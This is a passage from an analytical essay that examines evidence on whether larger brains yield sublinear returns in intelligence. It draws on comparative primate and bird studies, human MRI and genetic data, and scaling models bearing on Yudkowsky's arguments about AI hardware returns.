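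Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues compared scores built from these counts with brain volume in 68 living species. After adjusting for shared ancestry, they found that a species whose brain was one standard deviation larger scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. The figure for EQ was 0.26, just short of statistical significance.

They then used the relation to estimate scores for 68 extinct species and for living humans, for whom the field data has no counts. The estimates were 1.3 standard deviations above the primate average for *Australopithecus afarensis*, 3.6 for *Homo erectus*, 5.1 for humans and 5.3 for Neanderthals.

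The fossil species' scores can't show whether returns diminish, because the team calculated them with a straight-line formula that builds in constant returns. The team measured only the volume of each species' braincase and converted it to a score. Every extra 100 cm³ adds 0.42 to the score, whether the species is an australopithecine or a Neanderthal.

The human score depends heavily on this assumption. The largest brain among the species with real data was the western gorilla's, at 490 cm³, and a human brain is 2.75 times as large. If ability rises in a straight line with brain volume, going from a gorilla's brain size to a human's adds 2.3 times as much ability as going from a quarter of a gorilla's brain size to a gorilla's. If ability rises logarithmically, the step to humans adds only 0.7 times as much. Brain volume predicted the scores of living species somewhat better than its logarithm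 did, with a standardised slope of 0.55 against 0.44. This is weak evidence for the straight line, since the few great apes strongly influence the comparison.

Even with a straight line, the estimated gap between humans and chimpanzees depends on how the line is fitted. The team averaged the results of three methods, which put humans 2.5, 3.9 and 5.1 standard deviations above chimpanzees.

As a check, the team compared its scores with the Transfer Index, a measure of mental flexibility. An animal learns which of two objects brings a reward, and the experimenter then switches the reward to the other object. In 1999, Michael Beran and colleagues used results from 116 primates of 12 genera to estimate the index for extinct hominins. The two sets of scores agree closely, but this was almost inevitable because Beran's estimates for fossils are also a linear function of braincase volume. In Beran's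 original data, performance correlated slightly more strongly with body size than with braincase volume, with rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.83.

Living species also fall far from the line. The gorilla scores 0.02, almost average, while the tufted capuchin scores 0.37 with a brain of 67 cm³. Guinea baboons and yellow baboons have brains of nearly the same size, yet one species scores 0.74 above average and the other 0.76 below. Field counts record what animals habitually do, and a gorilla surrounded by edible leaves has little reason to use tools. That may be why gorillas do so much worse here than great apes do in the laboratory.

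### Shared ancestry, eyes and hands

Comparisons between species must account for the resemblance between relatives. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans all have large brains, and great apes as a group do well on tests, but they may have inherited both traits from a common ancestor. Counting them as four separate cases would therefore exaggerate the evidence. Researchers now usually correct for this by using the family tree to estimate how similar two species should be through descent alone. Among primates, brain size still correlates with tested ability after this correction.

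The correction can't show that the extra brain tissue is for thinking, because larger brains also handle more detailed vision, finer control of the hands and the running of a larger body. *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size* (Song, Heldstab and colleagues, 2026) compared these functions. Brain size predicted sensory, motor and cognitive measures with nearly equal strength, and all three somewhat less strongly than it predicted body size. Song and colleagues conclude that primate cognition evolved tightly together with the senses and movement. They reject the suggestion that the link between brain size and cognition is spurious, which some researchers had made because fish do as well as primates on various tests.

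The thinking part of a brain may not be separable from the rest. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* argues that all behaviour depends on many regions at once, and that the line between "cognitive" and "non-cognitive" regions doesn't match how brains work or evolve. If so, there is no correct way to subtract the tissue that runs the body, as EQ tries to do. The slope across primates would then reflect changes in the whole animal, including its eyes, hands and way of life, so it would be an unreliable guide to what the same animal would gain from a larger brain.

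### Self-control, from birds to apes

In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues extended the comparison well beyond primates by testing 567 animals of 36 species on two tasks, which *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes. In the A-not-B task, an animal learns that food is always in the same place, then watches the experimenter move it, and makes an error if it searches the old place. In the other task, the animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent one, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall.

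Absolute brain volume predicted success better than any other measure the team tried, and social group size wasn't a strong predictor. This seems to extend the primate result to mammals and birds in general.

MacLean's own analysis found a significant link between brain size and A-not-B performance among monkeys and apes (*p* < 0.01) but none among other mammals (*p* = 0.71), so it did not show that the relation holds across mammals. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reanalysed the A-not-B results and found that monkeys and apes did better than chance, while rodents, birds (only three species), and lemurs and their relatives did not. The lack of a link among other mammals might therefore reflect the difficulty of the task, since a test can't rank the species that fail it.

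The cylinder task only requires an animal to hold back a movement that won't work, whereas self-control usually means turning down a small reward now for a larger one later. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* ranks this skill among the least demanding kinds of self-control, though it may be necessary for the harder kinds.

That study gave the cylinder to three members of the crow family, and they did as well as great apes. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, less than a twentieth of a chimpanzee's. Among birds, though, species with larger brains tended to do better. The result in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* is harder to reconcile with any rule based on brain size. Great tits, whose brains weigh about a gram, succeeded in about 80% of trials, more than most of the larger-brained species tested in earlier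 studies.

The crows succeed partly because they have many neurons for the size of their brains. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported in 2016 that parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A large share of these are in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex and some neighbouring structures. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons there, against perhaps 8 billion in a chimpanzee's cortex. The chimpanzee therefore has about seven times as many of these neurons, though its brain is more than twenty times as heavy.

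Parrots are also a problem for the idea that neuron number predicts ability. They have many pallial neurons and, like crows and apes, do well when they must wait for a better reward. But *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* found that four parrot species did markedly worse than crows on the cylinder task, though they improved quickly with practice. Either parrots are bad at holding back a movement, in which case having many neurons doesn't guarantee that skill, or the cylinder task is a poor test of it.

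The improvement with practice makes the second explanation plausible. An animal that has met transparent barriers before has an advantage, and a very hungry animal may lunge at food that a calmer one would approach from the side. Testing more animals may not average out such differences, because a whole species may share the same temperament or feeding habits. The same apparatus also presents somewhat different problems to species that reach for food with a hand, a beak or a trunk.

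The birds show that a small brain with a different design can match a much larger one on at least some tasks. Mammals and birds have evolved separately for more than 300 million years, so it is not surprising that a single curve doesn't fit both. The primate curve may still be useful for primates, whose brains are much more alike in design.

### Elephants, whales and horses

Elephants and whales have far larger brains than ours but show no sign of matching our abilities. An elephant's brain weighs 4.5 to 5 kg. The modest correction for body size in *A farewell to EQ* removes most, but not all, of the elephant's advantage over humans in brain size. By that rule, a 1.35 kg brain in a 65 kg person is equivalent to a brain of about 4.4 kg in a five-tonne elephant. However, the rule comes from primates, and nobody has shown that it holds for an animal 30 times as heavy as a gorilla.

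Ranking species by cortical neurons gives a more believable order. Elephants have about a third as many as humans, and fewer than the usual estimate for chimpanzees. Whale neuron counts are still too disputed for a similar test. The ability of these animals is also hard to measure, because an animal without hands can't take most of the tests designed for monkeys. The belief that humans are smarter than whales therefore rests mainly on what humans have built.

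Across distantly related groups, the species evidence favours neuron number over brain size as a predictor of tested ability, but neither is enough on its own. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* notes that larger brains have more processing capacity, but larger bodies use more of it. Of two species with equal brains, the one with the smaller body should have the advantage. Neither absolute brain size nor EQ alone captures both effects.

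In 1998, the anatomist Maciej Henneberg questioned the link between brain size and intelligence. He pointed out that hominin brains had roughly tripled in size since the Pliocene, which began a little over five million years ago, but so had the brains of horses and their relatives. Nobody had found any sign that horses became more intelligent. He argued that the growth of hominin brains looks like a cause of intelligence because it coincided with improvements in tools.

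Henneberg supported this with 276 estimates of hominin braincase volume, 626 of body weight and 297 of height, and argued that brains had grown along with bodies. In 45 fossils with estimates of both, brain size rose in direct proportion to body size. He also thought humans have a high ratio of brain to body partly because our guts shrank as meat and food preparation made digestion easier, not because our brains grew exceptionally large. Human abilities would then come from changes in how the brain functions, which leave little trace in its gross anatomy.

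His account of body size doesn't fit the last million years, when brains grew far more than bodies did. The horse argument also relies on an absence of evidence. A horse that learned faster than its ancestors would have left no tools to show it, and nobody can test the extinct species. Horses could have gained some ability from larger brains without coming close to human ability.

Still, the horses show why it is risky to generalize from a single lineage. If a brain can triple in size without a conspicuous change in what the animal does, tripling isn't enough to explain the human case. A living horse has a larger brain than a chimpanzee, but few people would expect it to do better on tests of intelligence. Hominins started with primate brains and hands, which may have affected what they gained from brain growth.

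### Brain volume and test scores among people

Henneberg also held that brain size and intelligence correlate very weakly, if at all, among living people. Researchers have since been able to check this in large samples using magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which can measure a living person's brain.

If brain volume and test scores have a correlation of 0.25, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average has an expected score 0.25 standard deviations above average. Volume then accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores (0.25 squared), so people with small brains would often outscore people with large ones.

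The first MRI study, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 between brain size and tested ability in 40 college students, and estimates fell as samples grew. Michael McDaniel's 2005 analysis of 37 studies, covering 1,530 people, found a correlation of 0.29, or 0.33 after correcting for the narrow range of ability in many samples. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* cites the corrected figure. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found 0.24. One reason they found for the decline was that correlations were higher in published reports, averaging 0.30, than in unpublished results, which averaged 0.17.

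The estimate rises again when studies use better tests, because careless or very short tests add noise to the scores and hide part of any real relation. Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates reanalysed Pietschnig's data in 2017 using only healthy adults. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, they found a correlation of 0.31 overall and 0.39 in the studies with the best tests. Their analysis left out unpublished results, so these figures may be too high.

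Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, avoided the problem of selective publication by registering their analysis in advance. They studied 13,608 adults from UK Biobank, a large British medical study, and adjusted for age, sex, height and genetic ancestry. The correlation between brain size and tested ability was 0.19. Replacing the genetic measures with social deprivation and place of birth gave the same result. Most of the correlation came from grey matter.

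Their test had only 13 questions and a two-minute limit, and people's scores on different occasions correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. Correcting for this noise raises the correlation between brain size and test score from 0.19 to about 0.25. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, used a broader set of four tests with up to 18,426 people from the same project and found a correlation of 0.28.

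*Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, a 2022 paper by Pietschnig's group, found that the positive correlation holds up across many ways of selecting and analysing the studies. Lee and Morris (2025) put the current best estimate at about 0.25 and say they know of no other bodily measurement that correlates as highly with IQ. Henneberg's doubt that the correlation exists is therefore out of date, although he was right that it isn't strong.

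### Does the larger brain cause the higher score?

Families differ in wealth, nutrition and schooling, any of which might affect both brain growth and test scores. Comparing siblings removes most such differences. In *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families* (2000), Schoenemann, Budinger and colleagues reported that the correlation between brain size and test scores disappeared when they compared sisters. But the study had fewer than 100 people, so it could easily have missed a weak effect.

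Lee, McGue and colleagues repeated the comparison with far more people in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (2019). Among 1,022 participants in the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-imaging study, the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18 after correction for measurement error. The same comparison using head circumference in a second sample of 2,698 people gave a correlation of 0.19. Most of the relation therefore holds within families, and the earlier study probably found no relation because its sample was too small.

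Siblings can still differ in ways that affect both brain size and test scores, such as childhood illness. Genetic data help here because a child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random. If a larger brain raises intelligence, gene variants that enlarge the brain should also tend to raise scores. Variants that raise scores needn't enlarge the brain, since many could improve it in other ways.

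Lee and Morris describe 24 genetic sites with the strongest links to brain volume. At all 24, the variant associated with a larger brain was also associated with higher intelligence. Of 243 sites with strong links to intelligence, only 151 (62%) had effects on brain volume in the same direction, compared with about half expected by chance.

The pattern weakened when larger studies added more genetic sites linked to brain size. Lee and Morris think volume may be a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* reports an overall genetic correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence, so most genetic influences on intelligence seem to act other than by making the brain larger. Among people, then, brain size probably has a small effect on intelligence, less than that of other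 differences in the brain's design.

### From a correlation to a slope

Nave and colleagues found that scores were 0.14 standard deviations higher for each extra 100 cm³ of brain volume, which the correlation alone doesn't show. That is about 2.1 IQ points, since IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15. Ten percent of an average 1,350 cm³ brain is 135 cm³, which corresponds to 2.8 points. Adjusting for the test's unreliability, with the same correction that raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.25, brings this to about 3.7 points for each 10% of volume.

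Extending this slope to a brain a quarter the size of a human one gives different results depending on how the effect scales. If every 135 cm³ adds 3.7 points, the smaller brain's expected IQ is about 28 points lower, at 72. If each successive 10% increase in size adds 3.7 points, it is about 54 points lower, at 46. For a brain four times the size of ours, the gain is 112 points under the first assumption and 54 under the second.

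Both versions are based on the same data. In Nave and colleagues' sample, one standard deviation of brain volume is about 136 cm³, so about 95% of people should be within 20% of the average. The largest brain in that range is only 1.5 times the smallest. The two curves are nearly the same over this range, and the data are too noisy to distinguish them. Nave and colleagues also found that the relation seemed to weaken or disappear at the extremes of their sample. Nothing in the data supports extending it at full strength for several hundred more cubic centimetres.

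The slope would also mean something different if extended from people to chimpanzees. It comes from comparing fully grown brains within one species, whose members share roughly the same brain layout, long childhood and capacity for language. A chimpanzee's brain differs from a human's in more than size. If volume is a rough proxy for neuron number, the slope also understates the effect of extra neurons, because people's brains differ in volume for reasons unrelated to neurons. The slope overstates the effect of size if some unmeasured advantage separately enlarges brains and raises scores.

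IQ points show where someone stands among other people, not how much ability they have, and nobody has defined what a difference of 28 points would mean for an animal that can't take the test. This makes it hard to use the small human slope to settle whether size or design separates us from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky believes design accounts for most of the difference, and one could argue for this on the grounds that 28 points is too little to explain it. That argument works only if the slope holds far outside the range in which anyone has measured it, and if both species have a score on the same scale.

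## Whether a fourfold larger brain implies sublinear returns

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the growth of the hominin brain. The argument for sublinear returns has three premises:

1. Brains grew about fourfold between apes and humans.
2. Ability grew by less than fourfold.
3. Brain design did not get worse.

It follows that four times the tissue gave less than four times the ability. The argument against sublinear returns starts from the same growth:

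1. Brains grew only about fourfold.
2. Ability grew by much more than fourfold.
3. Better design accounts for little of the gain.

Improvements in brain design complicate only the argument against sublinear returns, because if design improved, larger brains produced less of the gain in ability than the total suggests. Evidence that ability grew less than fourfold is therefore nearly enough to show that returns were sublinear. Growth of more than fourfold would count against sublinear returns only if better design didn't produce the excess.

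### Finding a scale for ability

Suppose three animals have brains of 100, 200 and 400 cm³ and score 1, 2 and 3 on a test. Each doubling of brain size adds one point, so returns look logarithmic. If we instead score the same performances as 2, 4 and 8, the animals keep the same order, but the score doubles whenever brain size does, so returns are linear. Scoring them as 1, 10 and 100 would make returns superlinear.

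An ordinal scale records only order, like places in a race, and any rescoring that keeps the order is equally valid. An interval scale also has equal steps, but its zero is arbitrary. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as weight, has equal steps and a true zero. "Four times as much" is meaningful only on a ratio scale. Brain size is measured on a ratio scale. Strictly speaking, intelligence tests only rank people, though psychologists usually treat IQ points as equal steps.

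None of the familiar measures gives a usable multiple for the gap between humans and apes. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues put humans 2.5 to 5.1 standard deviations above chimpanzees, but a standard deviation measures spread on a scale without a true zero, so the difference can't be converted into a ratio and compared with a fourfold larger brain. Chess ratings express odds of winning, and the gap would have no limit because a chimpanzee would lose every game. If we count solved tasks, the result depends on which tasks we include, since apes would do respectably on foraging problems and score zero on algebra. Apes would also score zero on economic output. Human economic output has multiplied in the last few centuries without any growth in brains, so it can't depend on brain size alone.

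Laboratory tests that both species can attempt avoid the zeros, but the multiples vary widely between tests. The table uses results collected in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024). Its last column gives the power of brain size by which performance would have risen if fourfold growth of the brain had caused the whole difference. Returns are superlinear if this power is above 1 and sublinear if it is below 1.

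| Test | Ape | Human | Human advantage | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in recalling where six numerals flashed on a screen | 65% | 80% | 1.2 times | 0.15 |
| Average length of utterance, in units of meaning, for a bonobo and a child taught alike | 1.15 | 3.19 | 2.8 times | 0.74 |
| Cards tracked in a pair-matching game | under 4 | 12 | over 3 times | over 0.79 |
| Trials needed to learn to pick the odd object out, against children aged 3 to 5 | 2,208 | 203 | 11 times | 1.72 |
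| The same test, against children aged 6 | 2,208 | 96 | 23 times | 2.26 |

Returns are therefore strongly sublinear or strongly superlinear depending on the test. Even within one test, the ratio depends on how performance is measured. On the numeral test, humans were right 1.2 times as often as the chimpanzees, but the chimpanzees made 1.75 times as many mistakes, and the odds of a correct answer were 2.2 times as high for humans. The comparisons are also uneven, because the chimpanzees had practised the numeral test for a year and the children's advantage at finding the odd object is partly due to instruction.

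Cantlon and Piantadosi prefer a more basic quantity, information capacity, which is how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. Capacity has a ratio scale, but it is an input to ability, and the two can rise at very different rates. For example, noticing the repetition in ABAB requires holding four letters in memory. An animal whose memory grows from two items to three still fails this test, but it passes once its memory grows to four. Whether the returns on memory are steady or abrupt therefore depends on whether we count the items an animal can hold or the patterns it can find. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the same example to show how a gradual difference in one trait can produce a difference in kind in another.

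### Separating size from design

Suppose that someone has solved the problem of scale, and that humans turn out to have ten times the ability of chimpanzees. The simplest model with both causes in it is

ability = *q* × *N*^*a*

where *N* is brain size, *q* is the quality of the design, and *a* is the return on size. If brains grew fourfold, the tenfold gain in ability equals the improvement in *q* multiplied by 4^*a*. Each row below fits those two numbers exactly.

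| Improvement in design | Gain left for size to explain | *a* | Return on brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10-fold | 1.66 | superlinear |
| 2.5-fold | 4-fold | 1 | linear |
| 5-fold | 2-fold | 0.5 | sublinear |
| 10-fold | none | 0 | zero |

Choosing between the rows requires measuring *q*, the factor by which design improved, but fossils don't preserve a brain's wiring or how it learned. Returns are sublinear whenever *q* is more than a quarter of the total gain. That threshold is a 2.5-fold improvement in design for a tenfold gain and a 25-fold improvement for a hundredfold gain.

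The value of *a* also depends on the choice of *N*. If thinking depends on cortical neurons, which perhaps only doubled, *a* is 3.3, assuming no change in design. If 200 cm³ of every brain runs the body, the remainder grew more than sixfold between chimpanzees and living people, and *a* is about 1.2. Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* (2019) questions whether bodies need so much brain, since an elephant has no more limbs to move than a mouse and dinosaurs controlled their bodies with tiny brains.

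Under this model, anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view that design accounts for most of the difference between the species has to accept sublinear returns on brain size if ability grew tenfold. If design contributed the larger factor, it improved ability at least 3.2-fold (the square root of ten). Size then contributed less than 3.2-fold from four times the tissue, so *a* is below 0.83. With linear returns, size would have contributed a factor of four, and design could have contributed more than that only if ability grew more than sixteenfold.

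Dividing the credit between size and design is somewhat artificial, because each makes the other more valuable. In the table's third row, a larger brain alone would raise ability from 1 to 2, a better design alone would raise it from 1 to 5, and both together raise it to 10. Of the nine units gained, one comes from size alone, four from design alone, and four from having both. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a million-dollar innovation that improves all of a company's processes by 1%, which is a bad purchase for a company worth ten million dollars and a good one for a company worth a billion.

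A better design may also change *a* itself. In the 2008 exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky discussed the observation that people seem to gain chess rank linearly with time spent studying, while a search program needs exponentially more time for the same gains. His explanation was that the computer Deep Blue searched the raw tree of possible moves, while its opponent, Garry Kasparov, searched for regularities in the game. If brain design improved in this way, no single value of *a* describes all of hominin evolution.

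It is also somewhat unclear what counts as "the same design, but larger" for an organ that organises itself as it grows. According to *Evolution of the human brain*, the cortex folds in coordination with its wiring, which keeps the brain smaller and faster than it would otherwise be. The benefits of this folding belong to the return on size if growth produces it automatically, but to *q* if it required separate genetic changes.

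### Yudkowsky's reading of the record

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that if biology suggested anything, it was that the returns to processing power aren't logarithmic on the way to human intelligence. He put the human brain at three times, and the prefrontal cortex at six times, the size expected in a standard primate of our body size. He made his conclusion conditional on programmers improving the software at least as well as natural selection did, and warned that biological analogies of this kind are always risky.

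A fourfold increase is only two doublings, and a sixfold increase is about 2.6. A logarithmic law doesn't limit how much ability each doubling adds. If a chimpanzee's ability is 10 and a human's is 100, the law fits a fourfold increase if each doubling adds 45 units, taking ability from 10 to 55 to 100. A large difference in ability over two doublings can therefore rule out only logarithmic laws with small gains per doubling.

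A law this steep gives implausible results for smaller brains. If ability falls by 45 units each time brain size halves, it reaches zero at about 326 cm³, only 14% below the size of a chimpanzee's brain. Yet capuchin monkeys have some ability with brains of 67 cm³. A defender could reply that the law holds only for large brains, or that better brain design accounts for much of the increase in ability. If design improved ability fivefold, size alone would raise it from 10 to 20, and the zero point would fall to 95 cm³. That is still larger than a capuchin's brain, but a capuchin's brain also has a somewhat different design.

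Yudkowsky's condition about software weakens the claim further, because it makes the claim about size and design improving together. Their combined effect can rise at any rate even if the return on size alone is logarithmic. He also didn't assume high returns on hardware in general. In the same 2008 discussion, he imagined an AI that improves only ten times faster with 10,000 times the computing power. This corresponds to an *a* of 0.25, which is steeply sublinear, though he considered the tenfold increase quite a speedup.

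By 2013 he had become more cautious. He wrote that the fourfold difference in brain size "tells us very little", because most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are almost certainly in the algorithms. His main reason was that selection can change organ size quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold were enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have produced one much sooner.

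Hominid brains evidently could have grown faster than they did. Fourfold growth over three million years, or about 120,000 generations of 25 years each, works out at a little over 0.001% per generation. At 0.1% per generation, it would have taken about 35,000 years. Growth may have been slow because larger brains needed design improvements that had not yet evolved, but this is only one possible reason. A larger brain also needs more food and makes birth harder. If its benefits only slightly exceeded these drawbacks, brains would have grown slowly even if nothing about their design needed to change.

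Yudkowsky kept a narrower claim that is easier to defend. He argues that getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take a hundredfold larger brain, even though the brain had to accommodate millions of years of improvements in its algorithms. This is his answer to the objection that linear gains in ability always require exponentially more hardware.

A hundredfold increase in brain size would be 6.6 doublings, but a fourfold increase is only two. Any theory in which each step of ability requires a doubling of hardware, and in which seven such steps separate humans from apes, is therefore false. A theory with only two steps is still possible, but it offers little support for the "intelligence fizzle". If size explains the whole difference in ability between apes and humans, each doubling added half of that difference, and another doubling that added as much would be an enormous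 gain. Someone who expects a fizzle can avoid this conclusion by attributing most of the gain to better design. The fourfold growth then no longer shows how much a doubling adds, but large gains must have come from something other than hardware.

Comparisons among modern humans rule out some extreme claims in the other direction. Yudkowsky notes that a brain 25% larger than average can't automatically produce superintelligence, because some people have brains that large and aren't superintelligent. If a brain that size gave even ten times the ability, *a* would have to be about 10. He also notes that von Neumann's scientific output was well over twice the average person's, though his brain was evidently not twice as large, and takes this as a sign that other factors can greatly raise scientific output without a much larger brain.

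### The case that size did most of the work

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that a general, inherited increase in information capacity is enough to explain human intelligence. They reject "silver bullet" theories, in which the explanation is one special adaptation, such as grammar or the ability to reason about other minds. A species' supply of cortical neurons depends on how many precursor cells the embryo has and how long those cells keep producing neurons. They propose that a few genetic changes that prolonged this period could have enlarged every mental capacity at once.

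Their evidence is that apes partly succeed at nearly everything once thought uniquely human, but fail as they have to keep track of more things. The bonobo in the table could follow spoken instructions and used word order to interpret them, but had trouble when asked to hand over two things at once. In one study of imitation, some chimpanzees and capuchins learned to open puzzle boxes in one or two stages, but only children copied the three-stage solution.

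This is good evidence that the human advantage is general, but a general advantage needn't come from size. A better learning rule throughout the cortex would also improve memory, tool use and language together. Cantlon and Piantadosi's own account of childhood shows how capacity can grow without much new tissue. Children can typically relate two things at age two, three at age five and four at age eleven, and a five-year-old's brain already has most of its adult volume.

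Neuron density is also a problem for the proposed mechanism. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe the biological change as an increase in neuron density, which they expect to raise information capacity exponentially. But if the number of cortical neurons only about doubled while the brain more than tripled in size, as the usual estimates suggest, their density fell.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a theorem about computers to show that a small increase in capacity can change what a mind can do. If a computer's memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*), where *n* is the length of its input, it can recognise only "regular" patterns, which are those that a machine with a fixed number of memory states can check. It can't recognise indefinitely deep nesting, such as brackets within brackets. But the theorem is about how memory grows as inputs get longer without limit. A chimpanzee and a human each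 have a fixed amount of memory, so a fourfold difference between them doesn't cross the theorem's threshold. The ABAB example supports their point better because it involves small, fixed numbers of items.

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins, who also favours size, argues that the human brain expanded too quickly for its circuits to change deeply, and that evolution mostly made more copies of a standard unit, the cortical column. Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the same few million years, because he thinks mere enlargement would have been quicker. Both arguments depend on how long evolution takes to redesign a brain, which fossils and neuron counts do not show. The genome provides more direct evidence of changes in design.

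The biologist Gerhard Roth gives another reason to think that brain design may have had little room to improve. He told Scientific American that the circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events have the same basic arrangement in honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals. If distant lineages evolved the same arrangement, it may be close to the best available. But this shared arrangement doesn't include whatever is special about language, and similar circuits can be connected to one another in very different ways.

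Those connections also seem to matter among people. In 2009, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues found that people whose brain areas communicate through fewer intermediate areas tend to have higher IQs. Edward Bullmore's group found that, among 29 people, those whose brain areas communicated most directly and quickly had the best working memory. These are correlations, and the second sample is small, but they suggest that *q* varies among brains of similar size, so there is no good reason to hold it constant between species.

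Studies disagree about whether the brain's proportions changed. Live Science's *Brain Size Didn't Drive Evolution, Research Suggests* describes a 2013 comparison of 17 species spanning 40 million years, which found that changes in the relative size of brain regions, rather than in total size, accounted for three-quarters of brain evolution. Growth of the prefrontal cortex was especially important in great apes. By contrast, Scientific American's *Gorillas Agree* reports that human frontal lobes are no larger than expected for the rest of the brain, and that since the split from chimpanzees they have grown relative to other regions at an unremarkable rate. The 2013 study measured changes in anatomy, not their effect on ability, so it doesn't show that design produced three-quarters of human ability.

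The abilities of small-brained hominins are also difficult to explain by brain size alone. Barras reports that some of them made complex stone tools that probably required language. If so, a brain not much larger than an ape's could support an ability that apes lack, provided it had the right design. But the inference from tools to language is uncertain, and the toolmakers left no other record of any speech.

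### People with very small brains

Modern people with unusually small brains provide the closest thing to a comparison that holds design constant. The psychologist John Skoyles collected such cases in 1999. Humphrey, in *Commentary on Skoyles on Brain-Expertise*, concludes from them that IQ stops rising with brain size above about 750 cm³, so *Homo erectus* may have been as clever as we are by this measure. One case is Daniel Lyon, who had half the normal brain mass and, according to the description Humphrey quotes, "nothing defective or peculiar about him". Humphrey suggests that the extra tissue is mainly a reserve against damage, which became useful once people began living into their sixties and seventies.

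Cases like Lyon's can't establish that IQ levels off at 750 cm³, which would mean returns close to zero above that size. Among living people, IQ is on average 3.7 points higher for each additional 10% of brain volume. If this slope holds down to half the usual volume, people with brains that size would have an average IQ of between 73 and 82, and individual scores vary so much that between 3 and 11% of them would still reach 100. A few people with tiny brains and normal intelligence are therefore compatible with a steady benefit from size, especially since doctors are more likely to write up a surprising case.

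Brains this small are also extremely rare in healthy people. TalkOrigins' *Creationist Arguments* describes a 1939 survey of 12,000 American skulls in which the smallest normal skull was 910 cm³ and only 29 were at or below 1,050 cm³. People with microcephaly, a condition that severely limits brain growth, can have brain volumes as low as 600 cm³, and their intelligence is below normal. These cases don't isolate the effect of size either, because whatever stunted the brain may also have disrupted its wiring.

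The 910 cm³ skull is more informative about the difference between humans and chimpanzees. It held a brain about 2.4 times the size of a chimpanzee's, which is 1.3 doublings, whereas a fourfold increase is two. Nobody tested this person's intelligence, but if they could talk and reason like other people, a human brain can do so with well under four times the volume of a chimpanzee's.

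## What brain growth says about the benefits of thinking

Yudkowsky also treats brain size itself as evidence about returns to intelligence, which avoids having to compare the abilities of different species on a scale that nobody has. Brain tissue uses energy that an animal could use for something else, so natural selection should favour more of it only if the extra thinking leads to more surviving offspring than the alternatives would. Hominin brains grew larger and used more energy over about three million years, and he infers that more thinking kept benefiting hominins more than other uses of that energy would have.

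The argument assumes a rough equilibrium between organs. If an extra calorie a day would improve an animal's fitness more in its immune system than in its brain, animals with slightly smaller brains and stronger immune systems would leave more descendants. Selection would shift calories from the brain to the immune system until an extra calorie added about the same fitness in either organ.

Suppose a mutation improves the brain's design, so that the same thinking takes 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. The animal's descendants could think as much as before with a smaller brain, or keep the larger brain and think more. If they already outwit every deer they hunt, thinking more won't help them catch more deer, so selection should shrink the brain.

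A bottleneck within the brain could have the same effect. Yudkowsky compares it to making meals that each need a hot dog and a bun. Every bun takes one unit of work, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second takes two, and so on. Nine meals take 54 units, 45 of them for hot dogs. Even if buns took no work, 54 units wouldn't be enough for a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs take 55. Similarly, improving one part of a brain may not allow much more thinking if another part takes a lot of resources to enlarge.

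Hominin brains grew instead of shrinking. Yudkowsky compares this with the Jevons paradox in economics, in which people use more of a resource after learning to use it more efficiently. Better light bulbs, for example, can raise total spending on lighting if people install enough extra lights. He concludes that during hominid evolution, greater cognition still significantly increased fitness, and larger brains still significantly increased cognition. He adds that we can infer very little from this about the exact shape of either curve.

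### How much the argument proves

A simple model shows which curves the argument excludes. Let *N* be the size of the brain, *q* the amount of cognitive work that each unit of brain does, and *c* the cost of each unit, measured in lost offspring. The brain does *qN* units of work in total, and *B* is the benefit of that work, also measured in offspring:

net fitness = *B*(*qN*) − *cN*

The brain is at its best size when a little more brain would add as much benefit as cost. If the benefit is the square root of the work done, this happens when *q*/(2√(*qN*)) = *c*, which gives *N* = *q*/(4*c*²). The table compares this with three flatter benefit curves, where *x* is the total work. The third column applies Yudkowsky's improvement from 20% to 19% and gives the brain's new energy use as a share of the body's original budget.

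| Benefit of *x* units of work | Best brain size | Energy use after the improvement | Brain growth if *c* halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* | *q*/(4*c*²) | 21% | 4 times |
| log *x* | 1/*c* | 20% | 2 times |
| 1 − 1/*x* | 1/√(*qc*) | 19.5% | 1.4 times |
| none beyond a fixed amount *w* | *w*/*q* | 19% | none |

An animal gives up *c*/*q* for each unit of work its brain does, so doubling the design quality *q* halves that amount. The brain then grows only if the best amount of work for the animal more than doubles. With a square-root benefit, the best amount quadruples, so the brain doubles in size. With a logarithmic benefit, the best amount exactly doubles, so brain size stays the same.

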